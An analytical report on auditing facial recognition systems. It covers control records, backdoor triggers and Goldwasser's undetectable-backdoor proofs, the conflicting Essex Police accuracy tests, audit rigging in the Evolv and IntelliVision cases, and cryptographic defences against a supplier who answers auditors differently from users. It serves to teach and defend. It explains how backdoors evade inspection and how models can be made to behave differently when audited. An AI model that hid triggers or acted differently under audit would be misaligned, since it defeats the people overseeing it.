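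Having volunteers walk past the camera tests more of the system, but a single miss is weak evidence because the National Physical Laboratory measured a miss rate of 11%. At that rate, the system would miss three out of three volunteers by chance only about once in 750 times if the misses were independent, so staff should investigate such a result.

Control records are good at finding widespread changes and poor at finding a single deletion. If an insider deletes k of N records at random, and c of the N are controls, the chance that he hits at least one control is approximately

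1 − (1 − k/N)^c.

If 20 of the 2,000 records on a list are controls, deleting 100 records at random would remove at least one control about 64% of the time. Deleting one record at random would remove a control 1% of the time, and an insider who wants to protect one particular man will not choose at random. Only the complete check against the case files would reliably reveal that deletion.

Controls can also test the people who guard the database. Testers can use an administrator's account to delete one control, replace another and add a third without authorisation, then record whether anyone notices and how long it takes. Someone outside the administrators' team should hold the list of controls, because an insider who knew which records were controls could tamper only with the others.

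### Why accuracy tests miss a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that changes its output when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. Someone can plant one by poisoning the training data, for example with wrongly labelled images that contain the trigger, or by interfering with the training itself. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that triggers for face recognition now include makeup, hats and glasses, and that such natural-looking triggers are especially hard to detect.

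Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, worked with a compromised network that classified 98.34% of ordinary test images correctly. Its trigger worked 99.19% of the time. If the trigger appeared in one ordinary photograph in 100,000, a buyer who tested such a network on 10,000 images would have only about a 10% chance of including it. An image that did include it would add one error to about 166 ordinary ones.

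Testing accessories one at a time would not be enough either, because a backdoor can require two triggers together. One that Raj and colleagues used worked 99.95% of the time with both triggers and 1.2% of the time with one missing. To test 50 accessories on one person, a tester would need 50 trials for single accessories, 1,225 for every pair and 19,600 for every group of three.

This network chose among a fixed set of people, which researchers call closed-set recognition. Police and border systems are open-set, because they compare templates of people who were not in the training data. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that closed-set backdoors worked poorly in that setting. Its supplementary results show that these backdoors also raised errors on clean images so much that probably nobody would use the system. An ordinary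 accuracy test would therefore catch crude attempts. But the paper also presents a training method that makes open-set backdoors effective, so open-set recognition offers no lasting protection.

An audit also needs to check parts of the system other than the matching model. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, studied 20 pipeline configurations and 15 attack scenarios and found that one backdoored model could compromise the entire system. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) considers the same risk in the software that detects masks and photographs, and says that researchers have studied that case very little.

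### Inspecting the weights and training data

An auditor with the model's weights can search for a trigger directly instead of waiting for one to appear in a test. The search looks for a pattern that makes many unrelated inputs produce the same output. When a trigger was present, Raj and colleagues' method included it among its five best guesses in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a brute-force search, but still missed it in about a quarter of cases.

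An auditor can check the training data for mislabelled people, unexplained sources and accessories that appear unusually often with one identity. Statistical methods can also find images that the model represents differently from others with the same label, but *From Detection to Correction* cautions that such analysis has difficulty detecting subtle backdoors. The model can be retrained or suspicious parts removed, but this is expensive for a large system.

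A blind test would show how far to trust a clean inspection report. A separate team could give the auditors 20 models, ten of them with planted triggers, and count both the triggers found and the false alarms. If the auditors found only six of the ten, their finding nothing in a supplier's model would be weak evidence that it had no triggers. The planted triggers would also have to resemble those a real attacker might use.

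Opinions differ on how realistic attacks through training data are. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* calls them "far from feasible", since outsiders often don't know which system they are attacking. That objection doesn't apply to the supplier, its employees or a contractor who provides training images.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a malicious supplier who trains a classifier for a client. The supplier keeps a secret key. With it, he can change any input x into a nearby input x′ that reverses the answer of the backdoored classifier h:

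h(x′) = −h(x),

where the two possible answers are 1 and −1. They proved two main results, which depend on what the client can examine.

The first construction applies to any training procedure and to a client who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The supplier can then add a backdoor based on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. No efficient test can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. An inspector who reads the model's code might still notice the signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

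The other result covers a client with full access to the weights and training data, but only for networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose output layer is the only part that training changes. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption, are hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network under a different assumption.

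They conclude broadly that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their proofs for inspectors with full access to the model do not cover the deep networks in current face recognition products, where training adjusts every layer. They call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The proofs also concern small, calculated changes to a digital input, which might be lost when a camera photographs a face. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will find every backdoor.

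*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned data has less power, because a trigger rule that is easy to install this way can also be reconstructed. If training can teach the model to recognise triggers from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can recover the rule by running the same training. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of model. The result is less helpful to an auditor who has never seen the trigger, because the proof assumes that the defender already has examples and does not cover detecting whether a backdoor exists.

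Some defences do not require anyone to find the backdoor. The client can supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed, although this is expensive and harder to arrange when the supplier also designs the model. Randomised smoothing can disable triggers that rely on small changes to the input, but a supplier who knows the noise level can plant one that needs a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on mathematical properties of the correct answers. It is unclear whether face identity has suitable properties, so a client who can't verify the training still has to trust the supplier.

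## Repeating a test independently and explaining different results

A buyer who has to trust a supplier can still ask independent testers to repeat the supplier's measurements, but the testers may get very different results. In March 2026 Essex Police published two evaluations of its live facial recognition software, both at a threshold of 55. One found a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% and the other 51%. The teams repeated the test in different ways, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that either made a mistake.

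### Three ways to repeat a test

The easiest way to repeat a test is to rerun it with the same recordings, watchlist, software version and settings. The scores should be the same. If they aren't, someone has changed the software, misreported a setting or miscounted. A rerun can't show that the original recordings were unrepresentative, because it uses them again.

Essex Police reran its own footage after a false alert in Southend in October 2024. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's review of how the technology affects different groups, explains that staff used the same watchlist of 1,322 people but lowered the threshold from 55 to 40. The software then picked out nine people, including the five from the live deployment. Staff thought the four new matches looked right but couldn't be sure. If they were right, the live system had missed at least four wanted people. But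 at the false alert rates the National Physical Laboratory measured at threshold 40, a crowd of that size would produce about one false alert if everyone were white, and about eight if it were as mixed as the laboratory's volunteers, so all four new matches could have been wrong. The rerun couldn't show whether they were, because there was no independent record of who walked past.

Testers can also repeat the method on new data, collected from new volunteers in new places. This exposes results that depended on the original people, streets or weather, and software that a supplier has tuned to one set of recordings. It doesn't expose a flaw in the method itself, since both tests would have the same flaw.

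A test of the system where it is deployed uses the operator's own cameras, computers, settings and reference photographs. It can reveal faults outside the algorithm, such as a badly placed camera or an outdated software version, but a poor result has many possible causes. The test also needs enough walks past the cameras to give a useful estimate of the error rate. Essex Police tried its system on its own officers in July 2024 and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45, but Jennings doesn't say how many walks they made, so we can't calculate an upper bound on the error rate from the result.

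Volunteers on a test watchlist are better subjects than real suspects, because nobody knows how many real suspects pass unrecognised. Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten "operational" trials on people it wanted, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards*.

### The two Essex tests

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluated NEC's algorithm on footage from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff. For its 2026 test, the laboratory ran Corsight's Apollo 4 software on the same footage. The comparison between the two suppliers is fair because the people, light and cameras were identical.

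Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system on the street in February 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past marked police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in live use. Jennings calls this a broad replication of the earlier NEC test. The Cambridge test therefore repeated the earlier method on new data and also tested the deployed system.

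| | London and Cardiff recordings | Chelmsford street test |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Corsight Apollo 4 | Corsight, version not given in the force's account |
| Processing | Offline | Live |
| Filming | July and August 2022 | February 2025 |
| Cameras | Two, with their results combined | Essex Police vans |
| People | 401 volunteers, 3,988 walks | 188 actors, number of walks not given |
| Watchlist | 180,000 images, with false alerts scaled to 18,000 and 1,800 | Size not given; Essex lists average about 2,000 |
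| TPIR at 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| False matches | 7 alerts, involving 3 people | 6 people |
| Recognised most often | Black men | Men, and Black participants |

The watchlists can't explain the gap, since list size hardly affects TPIR and the test with the longer list had the higher TPIR. The mix of volunteers can't explain it either, because even white men, the group with the lowest TPIR in the recordings, reached 86%.

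### Whether chance could explain the gap

The accounts that the force and the press have given of the Cambridge study don't include the number of walks per actor or the number of actors on the watchlist. A worst-case calculation can do without the number of walks. Sampling error is largest if the system recognises each actor either always or never, because extra walks then add no information. With all 188 actors on the list, the standard error would be

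√(0.507 × 0.493 / 188) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

The National Physical Laboratory gives a standard error of 0.9 points for its result. The standard error of the difference is √(3.6² + 0.9²), or about 3.7 points, and the gap of 38.6 points is about ten times as large. If only 50 of the actors were on the list, the gap would still be more than five times its standard error. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if as few as about six were on it.

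This calculation accounts for chance in the choice of actors, but not for conditions that affected all of them, such as poor light. In the 2022 recordings, TPIR varied from 84% to 93% between filming days, a statistically significant difference. Even the lowest figure is far above 51%, but all five days were bright and sunny, so this range is a poor guide to results in Chelmsford in February.

### Possible causes

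Differences in counting could explain a large part of the gap. The National Physical Laboratory treated one walk past two cameras as a single opportunity, so a volunteer counted as recognised if either camera recognised her. Suppose each camera recognises people 51% of the time and the two are independent. The combined rate is then 1 − 0.49², or about 76%. If the Cambridge figure counts each camera separately, this difference alone could explain up to 25 of the 39 percentage points. Real cameras tend to miss the same people, so the true effect would be smaller.

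Reference photographs also affect the result. The laboratory photographed its volunteers on the day they walked, facing the camera, in even light and without glasses. Real watchlists contain older and worse pictures, so the 89% figure is close to a best case in this respect.

Results can also differ because of the cameras and the crowd. Essex Police warns in its operating procedure that a typical camera has enough resolution for only three or four people side by side, and that people in tight groups hide one another's faces. If the computer has too many faces to process, it skips frames and may miss alerts. An offline test on a faster computer, or without a time limit, would not reveal that problem.

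The software versions may also have differed. Two further runs would separate some of these causes. Testers could run the Chelmsford version on the 2022 recordings. If it reached about 89%, the version would be an unlikely cause. They could also run Apollo 4 offline on recordings from Chelmsford, using the same reference photographs. A result near 51% would point to the pictures, whereas one near 89% would point to the version, the settings or the live processing. This second run is possible only if someone kept the Chelmsford footage, since Essex Police normally deletes its footage within 31 days. Testers should arrange to keep the recordings before they start a test.

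The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, sensibly suggested that Essex Police bring the two teams together to explain why their results differed. The force's account of its response, *Live Facial Recognition*, mentions talks with the supplier, the committee and a scientific adviser, but no joint explanation by the two teams.

### Demographic findings that nearly agree

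Bland and Verrey found that the system recognised Black participants significantly more often than white ones, by about 10 in every 100. The National Physical Laboratory measured recognition rates of 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for white ones, and considered the difference not significant. Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when the results are expressed as odds, the number of people recognised for each one missed.

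In the recordings, the odds were about 9.9 for Black volunteers and 7.1 for white ones, a ratio of 1.4. A ten-point gap around an average of 51%, such as 56% against 46%, gives a ratio of 1.5. The relative advantage is almost the same, but it produces a smaller gap in percentage points near 90% because the system misses so few people at that level. "Not significant" also means only that chance could have produced the difference, so that result doesn't refute the Cambridge one.

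The findings on false matches point the same way. Four of the six people the system misidentified in Chelmsford were Black, compared with one in four participants. If the errors were unrelated to ethnicity, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. The laboratory found too few false alerts at threshold 55 to compare groups, but at 50 and below the differences were significant, and Black women had the highest rate. Jennings nonetheless summarises the Cambridge result as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification". Six people are too few to prove a disparity, but the result doesn't support that claim.

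### The pause, the advice and the restart

Essex Police last deployed the system on 26 August 2025 and then paused. Its documents differ on the reason. Jennings cites three false alerts in nine days and the Cambridge findings, while Essex Police mentions only the findings. The pause became public in March 2026 through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the audit took place in November, so it didn't cause the pause.

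The force then received conflicting advice on the threshold. Bland and Verrey suggested setting it below 55. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against setting it above 55, or below 50 without an exceptional need. He said 51 was possible, but finding 1.7% more wanted people was "not necessarily worth" 0.23% more false alarms.

The 0.23% fits the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 images. With a list of 2,000, false alerts would be about 90 times rarer, so the lower threshold would produce one extra false alert per 39,000 faces, or roughly one per deployment. That may still be too many for a force that recorded four false alerts in its first 76 deployments, but the trade-off is very different from the one in the advice. The benefit may differ too, since a system that misses half of the people on its list could gain more than 1.7 points from a lower threshold.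 By the laboratory's own criteria, a threshold of 50 is unfair with 18,000 images but fair with 1,800. Essex kept its threshold at 55, although its watchlist is close to the smaller size.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's announcement that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. This result doesn't show whether TPIR is 89% or 51%, because nobody knows how many listed people walked past unrecognised. The claim about false matches also depends on how the police classify alerts they never check in person. In June 2026, the Essex Police website listed 16 deployments with 145 alerts, all "positive", but only 118 "positive interventions". Some of the other 27 alerts may have been classified as positive based only on an operator's comparison of two pictures.

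The number of faces scanned is also uncertain. For the 76 deployments before the pause, Jennings gives 2,586,230 and the website gives "more than 108,000". The larger figure is more plausible, since a single deployment in October 2024 scanned 39,401. At the laboratory's rate, 2.6 million faces checked against a list of 2,000 would produce about 49 false alerts, and 108,000 faces would produce about two. The force recorded four, so only the larger figure leaves a discrepancy to explain. Perhaps the system gives everyone lower scores on the street than on the 2022 recordings, which would reduce both false and correct alerts and would fit the Cambridge result. But the system may also count the same person several times, and the laboratory's rate is based on just three people.

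### Results borrowed from other products and versions

Before Essex Police had its own tests, it relied on results for other forces' algorithms, including the NEC threshold mentioned earlier. The same test method and footage can be reused for different suppliers, but one algorithm's error rates don't apply to another because each algorithm produces different errors.

Supplier claims have a similar weakness. Jennings lists false match rates of 0.0005 to 0.0011 for four demographic groups, from a 2022 NIST test, as provided by Corsight. Computer Weekly reports that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited. Even if the rates are right, they apply to version Corsight_003 at a setting that allows about one false match per 1,000 comparisons. With a list of 2,000 images, that setting would raise a false alert for about 86% of passers-by, so no police force would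 use it. False match rates also don't measure how often the software recognises people in each group, which is where the Cambridge study found its clearest difference.

The supplier also said its algorithm identified 99.8% of people at a 2022 rally run by the US Department of Homeland Security. The same company's software identified 51% in Chelmsford. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew that their NEC algorithm had done well in NIST's tests, but *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* says they commissioned a separate evaluation to learn how it performed in operational conditions.

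An evaluation on real street video can still miss errors that occur in deployment. On 26 August 2025 the Essex system wrongly matched a passer-by to a photograph of a missing child, with a score of 75. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61, even with 180,000 images on the watchlist. The child's photograph was a side profile, whereas the laboratory's watchlist contained only custody-style pictures. A force that raised its threshold to 63 because the laboratory saw no false alerts at that level would still have stopped the passer-by.

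### Measuring a disguise against the ordinary miss rate

Nobody in either test was trying to defeat the system, though some of the laboratory's volunteers happened to wear sunhats and sunglasses. Bland and Verrey also examined whether covered faces were linked to the demographic differences. The two results still matter for tests of evasion because they show how much the ordinary miss rate can vary.

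A 60% miss rate for people in a cap and sunglasses means that the disguise has added 49 percentage points where the system misses 11% of people anyway, but only 11 points where it misses 49%. If m₀ is the miss rate without the disguise and m₁ the miss rate with it, then

E = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀)

is the share of otherwise recognisable people whom the disguise hides, provided that it never makes anyone easier to recognise. E is 55% in the first case and 22% in the second. A wanted man has a 60% chance of passing in both, so an audit should report m₁ as well as E. At the second site he could leave the cap at home and still have an almost even chance.

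Testers can't borrow m₀ from another study, since the ordinary miss rate may change with the street and the day. The street test described earlier measures it directly, because the same volunteers walk past with and without the disguise. In such a paired design, both walks should take place on the same day and in random order, so that changes in light or crowding don't favour either condition, and operators shouldn't know who is a volunteer. Here are invented results for 100 volunteers at each of two sites:

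| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised on both walks | 38 | 34 |
| Recognised only without the disguise | 51 | 17 |
| Recognised only with the disguise | 2 | 6 |
| Missed on both walks | 9 | 43 |

Let b be the number of people recognised only without the disguise, c the number recognised only with it, and n the number of volunteers. The disguise's effect and its standard error are

effect = (b − c) / n,

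SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

At Site A the effect is 49 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. At Site B it is 11 points, with a margin of about 9, so the disguise probably has some effect there. If the testers had instead compared 100 disguised people with 100 different undisguised people, the margin at Site B would have been about 14 points, and they couldn't have ruled out that the disguise had no effect. Pairing narrows the margin because it compares each volunteer's results with and without the disguise, which removes most of the variation caused by some faces being easier to recognise than others. If volunteers make several walks in each condition, testers should average each person's results before comparing the conditions.

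To test a pattern computed to mislead the model, testers need a third walk in the same cap or glasses without the pattern. Otherwise they may attribute to the pattern an effect that any cap or glasses would have had.

### When to test again

A change to the system can invalidate both the ordinary miss rate and the attack results. How much of the testing needs repeating depends on what changed.

| Change | Minimum new test |
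|---|---|
| Threshold | Recalculate both error rates from stored scores; repeat evasion tests if it rises and impersonation tests if it falls |
| Much larger watchlist | Measure false alerts at the new size |
| Matching model | Rerun stored recordings, set a new threshold, repeat all attack tests |
| Face detector or minimum face size | Rerun stored recordings, repeat attacks shown to the camera |
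| Camera, lens or position | New paired walks in place |
| Rules for reference photographs | Submit pictures that the system should reject |

Testers can recalculate error rates for a new threshold with little extra work if they plan for it. The National Physical Laboratory ran the software at a lenient threshold of 35 and stored the scores, so it could calculate the error rates for every higher setting without running the software again. Stored recordings also let testers check a software update without repeating the walks. Both versions process the same recordings, so even a small drop in performance is easy to see.

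Staff traced the false alert at Essex Police in October 2024 to a thumbnail-sized photograph, and Corsight reconfigured the software to reject small images. But in August 2025 the system accepted a 1.9-kilobyte image and produced another false alert. Someone could have tested the fix in a few minutes by uploading undersized pictures, then repeated the test after every update.

Jennings reports that during the pause Corsight also adjusted the force's algorithm to reduce the demographic difference and made it easier to manage new wide lenses. The software now waits until a live face is 60 pixels in size, up from 50, and rejects reference photographs in which the face is under 100 pixels wide, though that wouldn't exclude a large side profile. The 60-pixel rule should reduce false alerts, but it may also let someone pass unrecognised at the far edge of the camera's view, which is a reason to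 repeat evasion tests there. The Cambridge result predates all these changes, and the 2022 recordings can't show the effect of a new lens.

The force plans to review its positive alerts every quarter, which may reveal unfair treatment after an alert but can't show whether the system has begun to miss more people. A small on-site test could detect that change. If 30 volunteers on a test watchlist each walk past once, a system with a TPIR of 89% will miss ten or more of them in about 0.1% of such tests, compared with about 97% for a system with a TPIR of 51%.

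## Who audits, with what access, and how audits are rigged

The tests described so far work only if the supplier hands over the same product it sells and does not interfere with the results. Suppliers have reasons to do otherwise, and they often choose and pay the tester. A laboratory that depends on suppliers' fees has a motive to please them, even if it follows a standard exactly. A police force that tests a product it has already bought may not want to find that it chose badly. Regulators and academics have less to lose from a bad result, but they usually have less access to the system.

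### How a supplier can shape the result

The simplest way for a supplier to rig an audit is to submit a special version of the product, such as one with an unusually strict attack detector. An auditor can avoid this by buying the product through ordinary channels, under a name the supplier doesn't recognise. This works well for a phone app but badly for a street surveillance system, which the supplier installs and configures for each police force. The auditor can also ask for a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the model's file that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The string doesn't cover the threshold or the face detector unless the supplier includes them, and someone independent has to check it against the files on the operator's machine.

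Secret test sets keep suppliers from tuning their products to the test data. But suppliers learn a little about the set's contents from each round of results, so the tester has to keep adding new material. Secrecy also stops outsiders from repeating the test or checking that it was fair.

Some suppliers can recognise an audit under way, because the images come from a well-known collection or thousands of queries arrive from one account. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent adverts in its public ad library, repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted what turned up. Auditors can avoid detection by sending unannounced queries that look like ordinary use. Having volunteers walk past a street camera works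 well, as long as nobody tells the supplier which watchlist entries are theirs. But someone at the police force has to approve the test, and that person may tell the supplier about it.

A supplier who picks the place, time and settings of a test can get a good result without falsifying any measurements. Auditors can set the conditions and counting rules in writing before the test and publish them, but this doesn't help if the supplier wrote the plan.

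After the test, the supplier can still influence how the report is edited. Publishing the full report makes omissions visible, but suppliers object that it would also help attackers. The best-documented case of both the editing and the objection involves a weapons scanner.

### The Evolv test report

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells Evolv Express walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanners' sensitivity setting works like the threshold in face recognition, although they don't identify anyone. In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a test in which the scanner scored 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised this as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

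IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, Evolv paid for the test, drafted the scoring criteria and took the report through at least 14 drafts. The criteria gave far more weight to side features, such as working LED lights, than to detecting weapons.

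In a private version of the report, the scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it missed in 10 of 24 walks (42%), according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. With so few walks, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 63%, but even 22% is poor for a product whose maker claimed it detected all weapons. The overall average could still look good, since one score of 1.3 and ten perfect scores average 2.85.

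In a January 2022 draft, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 replied that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly, that it used tracked changes only to collect feedback, and that evaluators approved any change to their own comments. It added that such reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with Evolv's advertising.

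Evolv didn't dispute the private report's conclusions. It told IPVM that it had never asked for changes to the scores, and that publishing the details would show people how to get past the scanners. But IPVM quotes an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked, a day before publication, whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the audible alarm, though NCS4 kept that one.

Security concerns give NCS4 some reason to withhold the details, but very little reason to withhold the score. BBC News reported the score of 1.3 and the 42% figure without naming the types of knife, and NCS4 could have done the same.

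### Two cases at the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, filed a complaint against Evolv in November 2024. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises its two counts. The complaint alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and that false alarms rose to as much as 50% at settings that caught more weapons. It also alleged that Evolv advertised the NCS4 report without disclosing that the company had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences.

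In an example the FTC gives, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a school's Evolv scanner in October 2022, and someone used it to stab another student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, after which the false alarm rate was 50%. The FTC doesn't say whether this means that half of the alarms were false or that half of the people scanned set off false alarms.

A federal court in Massachusetts entered the agreed order on 5 December 2024. Under the text attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. It may make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it has evidence produced objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Certain schools could cancel their contracts. The order also lets FTC staff pose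 as customers without notice, so the agency can check what Evolv's salespeople tell buyers.

Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations and was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). This reading is generous to Evolv, because the complaint was about missed guns and knives. Evolv also had to correct its claims about UK government tests. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the company reworded them to "better reflect the process taken".

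IntelliVision, a California company, makes face recognition software used in products such as home security systems. It claimed that its anti-spoofing technology ensured that a photo or video could not trick the system. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim. The agency also alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people plus computer-made variants, rather than on millions of faces as advertised.

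The FTC's order against IntelliVision, finalised in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting how well its software detects spoofing. A violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the National Law Review. The order lasts 20 years (Faegre Drinker, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*).

The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for its claim, so the agency did not have to fool the software itself. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows its product best. The drawback is that the public still doesn't know how often a photograph fools the software, though no number of failed attacks could have proved the company's original claim.

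### What answers alone can prove

Even an independent auditor with an honest report may have tested the wrong system. Let a be the system that answers auditors and u the one that serves users. After n queries, the auditor's record is

(x₁, a(x₁)), (x₂, a(x₂)), …, (xₙ, a(xₙ)).

If a supplier can always tell auditors from users, it can give users a different system from the one it shows auditors. The audit record covers only the system shown to auditors, so it stays the same whatever system users get. No rule for judging that record can pass a good user system and fail a bad one, however many queries the auditor sends. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies this worst case, in which the supplier spots every audit query and sees them all before it answers any.

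Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume a less dishonest supplier. It answers truthfully during the audit and changes the model afterwards, but keeps the same answers to the audited queries in case the auditor asks again. The auditor wants to know the difference between two groups in the rate of positive decisions, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the width of the range that remains possible after the audit is

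2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor has queried. An auditor who has queried 1% of each group leaves a range of 1.98 out of 2. Only the shares matter, so no clever choice of queries can beat random sampling.

This bound is pessimistic in practice, because a supplier who used all of that freedom would have a model that decided every other case by group alone, and few customers would want that. But Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit the audited answers while closely following a different pattern elsewhere. They found that gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, could be that flexible, while linear models on large datasets were much easier to audit. They did not test face recognition, but modern face recognition networks are also very flexible.

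Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor some prior knowledge of what honest answers should look like, so that answers that differ too much from this raise suspicion. The defence assumes that this knowledge is correct and that the supplier doesn't know it exactly. The defence suits fairness audits, where a cheating supplier has to falsify some decisions. In a recognition test, a cheating supplier improves its score by naming the right person more often than its deployed system does, and correct answers don't look suspicious. To detect this, the auditor would need to know how the deployed system scores the same images.

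### Hiding the questions

Without such knowledge, a supplier needs to change very few answers. In Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper, the minimum is

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min,

where d is the true difference between the two groups, ε the largest difference that passes and n_min the number of queries about the smaller group. With 400 queries split evenly, two changed answers hide an excess of 0.01. Attack tests are just as fragile. To turn 6 successes in 300 attempts into a perfect result, a supplier has to change six answers.

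One auditing protocol keeps the supplier from learning which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and supplier agree on a large set of candidate inputs, and the supplier records a final answer to each. The auditor then retrieves a random subset of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing to the database's owner which entry was read. Retrieval from the largest database tested took under four seconds.

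The auditor also plants k check questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance from using the public service as a customer. If the supplier alters m of n answers and fails to recognise a check question with probability q, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

The researchers simulated a supplier that wants to hide half of a racial gap in predictions about criminal defendants. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, the supplier has to change 39 answers, and an auditor using 50 check questions catches it 68% of the time. When the audited cases are hidden among 2,778 candidates, the supplier changes 156 answers and the auditor catches it 90% of the time.

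Most of that gain depends on how cautious the cheating supplier is. Changing 156 answers removes the whole gap, which protects the supplier against an unlucky draw. A supplier willing to accept roughly an even chance of failing could remove half the gap by changing about 78 answers, or 2.8% of the candidates. That is the same share as in the ordinary audit, and the chance of detection falls back to 68%. The protocol still stops the supplier from correcting only the cases that count, but it worked poorly where one group was small. In a test on hate speech data, where that group made up 8% of the candidates, 50 check questions exposed the cheating less than 3% of the time.

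The supplier knows the whole candidate set, so it could also run a better system than the deployed product on all of it. Only the check questions connect the audit to the deployed product, and they work only if auditors can use the service without identifying themselves. Auditors can do this with a bank's login but not with police watchlist software, where they would have to collect the answers from unannounced walks by volunteers.

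### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier convince an auditor that a statement about a secret model is true without revealing anything else about the model. The supplier first commits to the model, then proves, for example, that the committed model recognises at least 90% of the people in a given set of test images.

Such proofs are becoming practical for at least one property, fairness. *FairZK* (2025) proves it for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It saves time by using the parameters and summary information about the inputs instead of running the model on a test dataset, so its speed doesn't carry over to proofs about recognition rates. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) covers models already in use. Users give the auditor commitments to the queries they sent, so the supplier can't alter its records of those queries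 before the audit.

A cryptographic proof guarantees only the statement the supplier proves. If the supplier saw the test images before committing to the model, it could have trained on them. If the proof covers only the matcher, the operator can still use a poor face detector or a different threshold. And if nobody checks that the deployed model is the committed one, the proof may apply to a model that isn't in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) is about such gaps between the assumptions behind cryptographic certification and its practice.

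A zero-knowledge proof about fixed images also can't replace a search for new attacks, in which each failed attempt guides the next. If the supplier will let an auditor run the software under supervision, comparing its commitment string with the deployed copy's is simpler and provides much of the same assurance. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the supplier won't let anyone see the model.

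### The case for more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need two kinds of access besides black-box access. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

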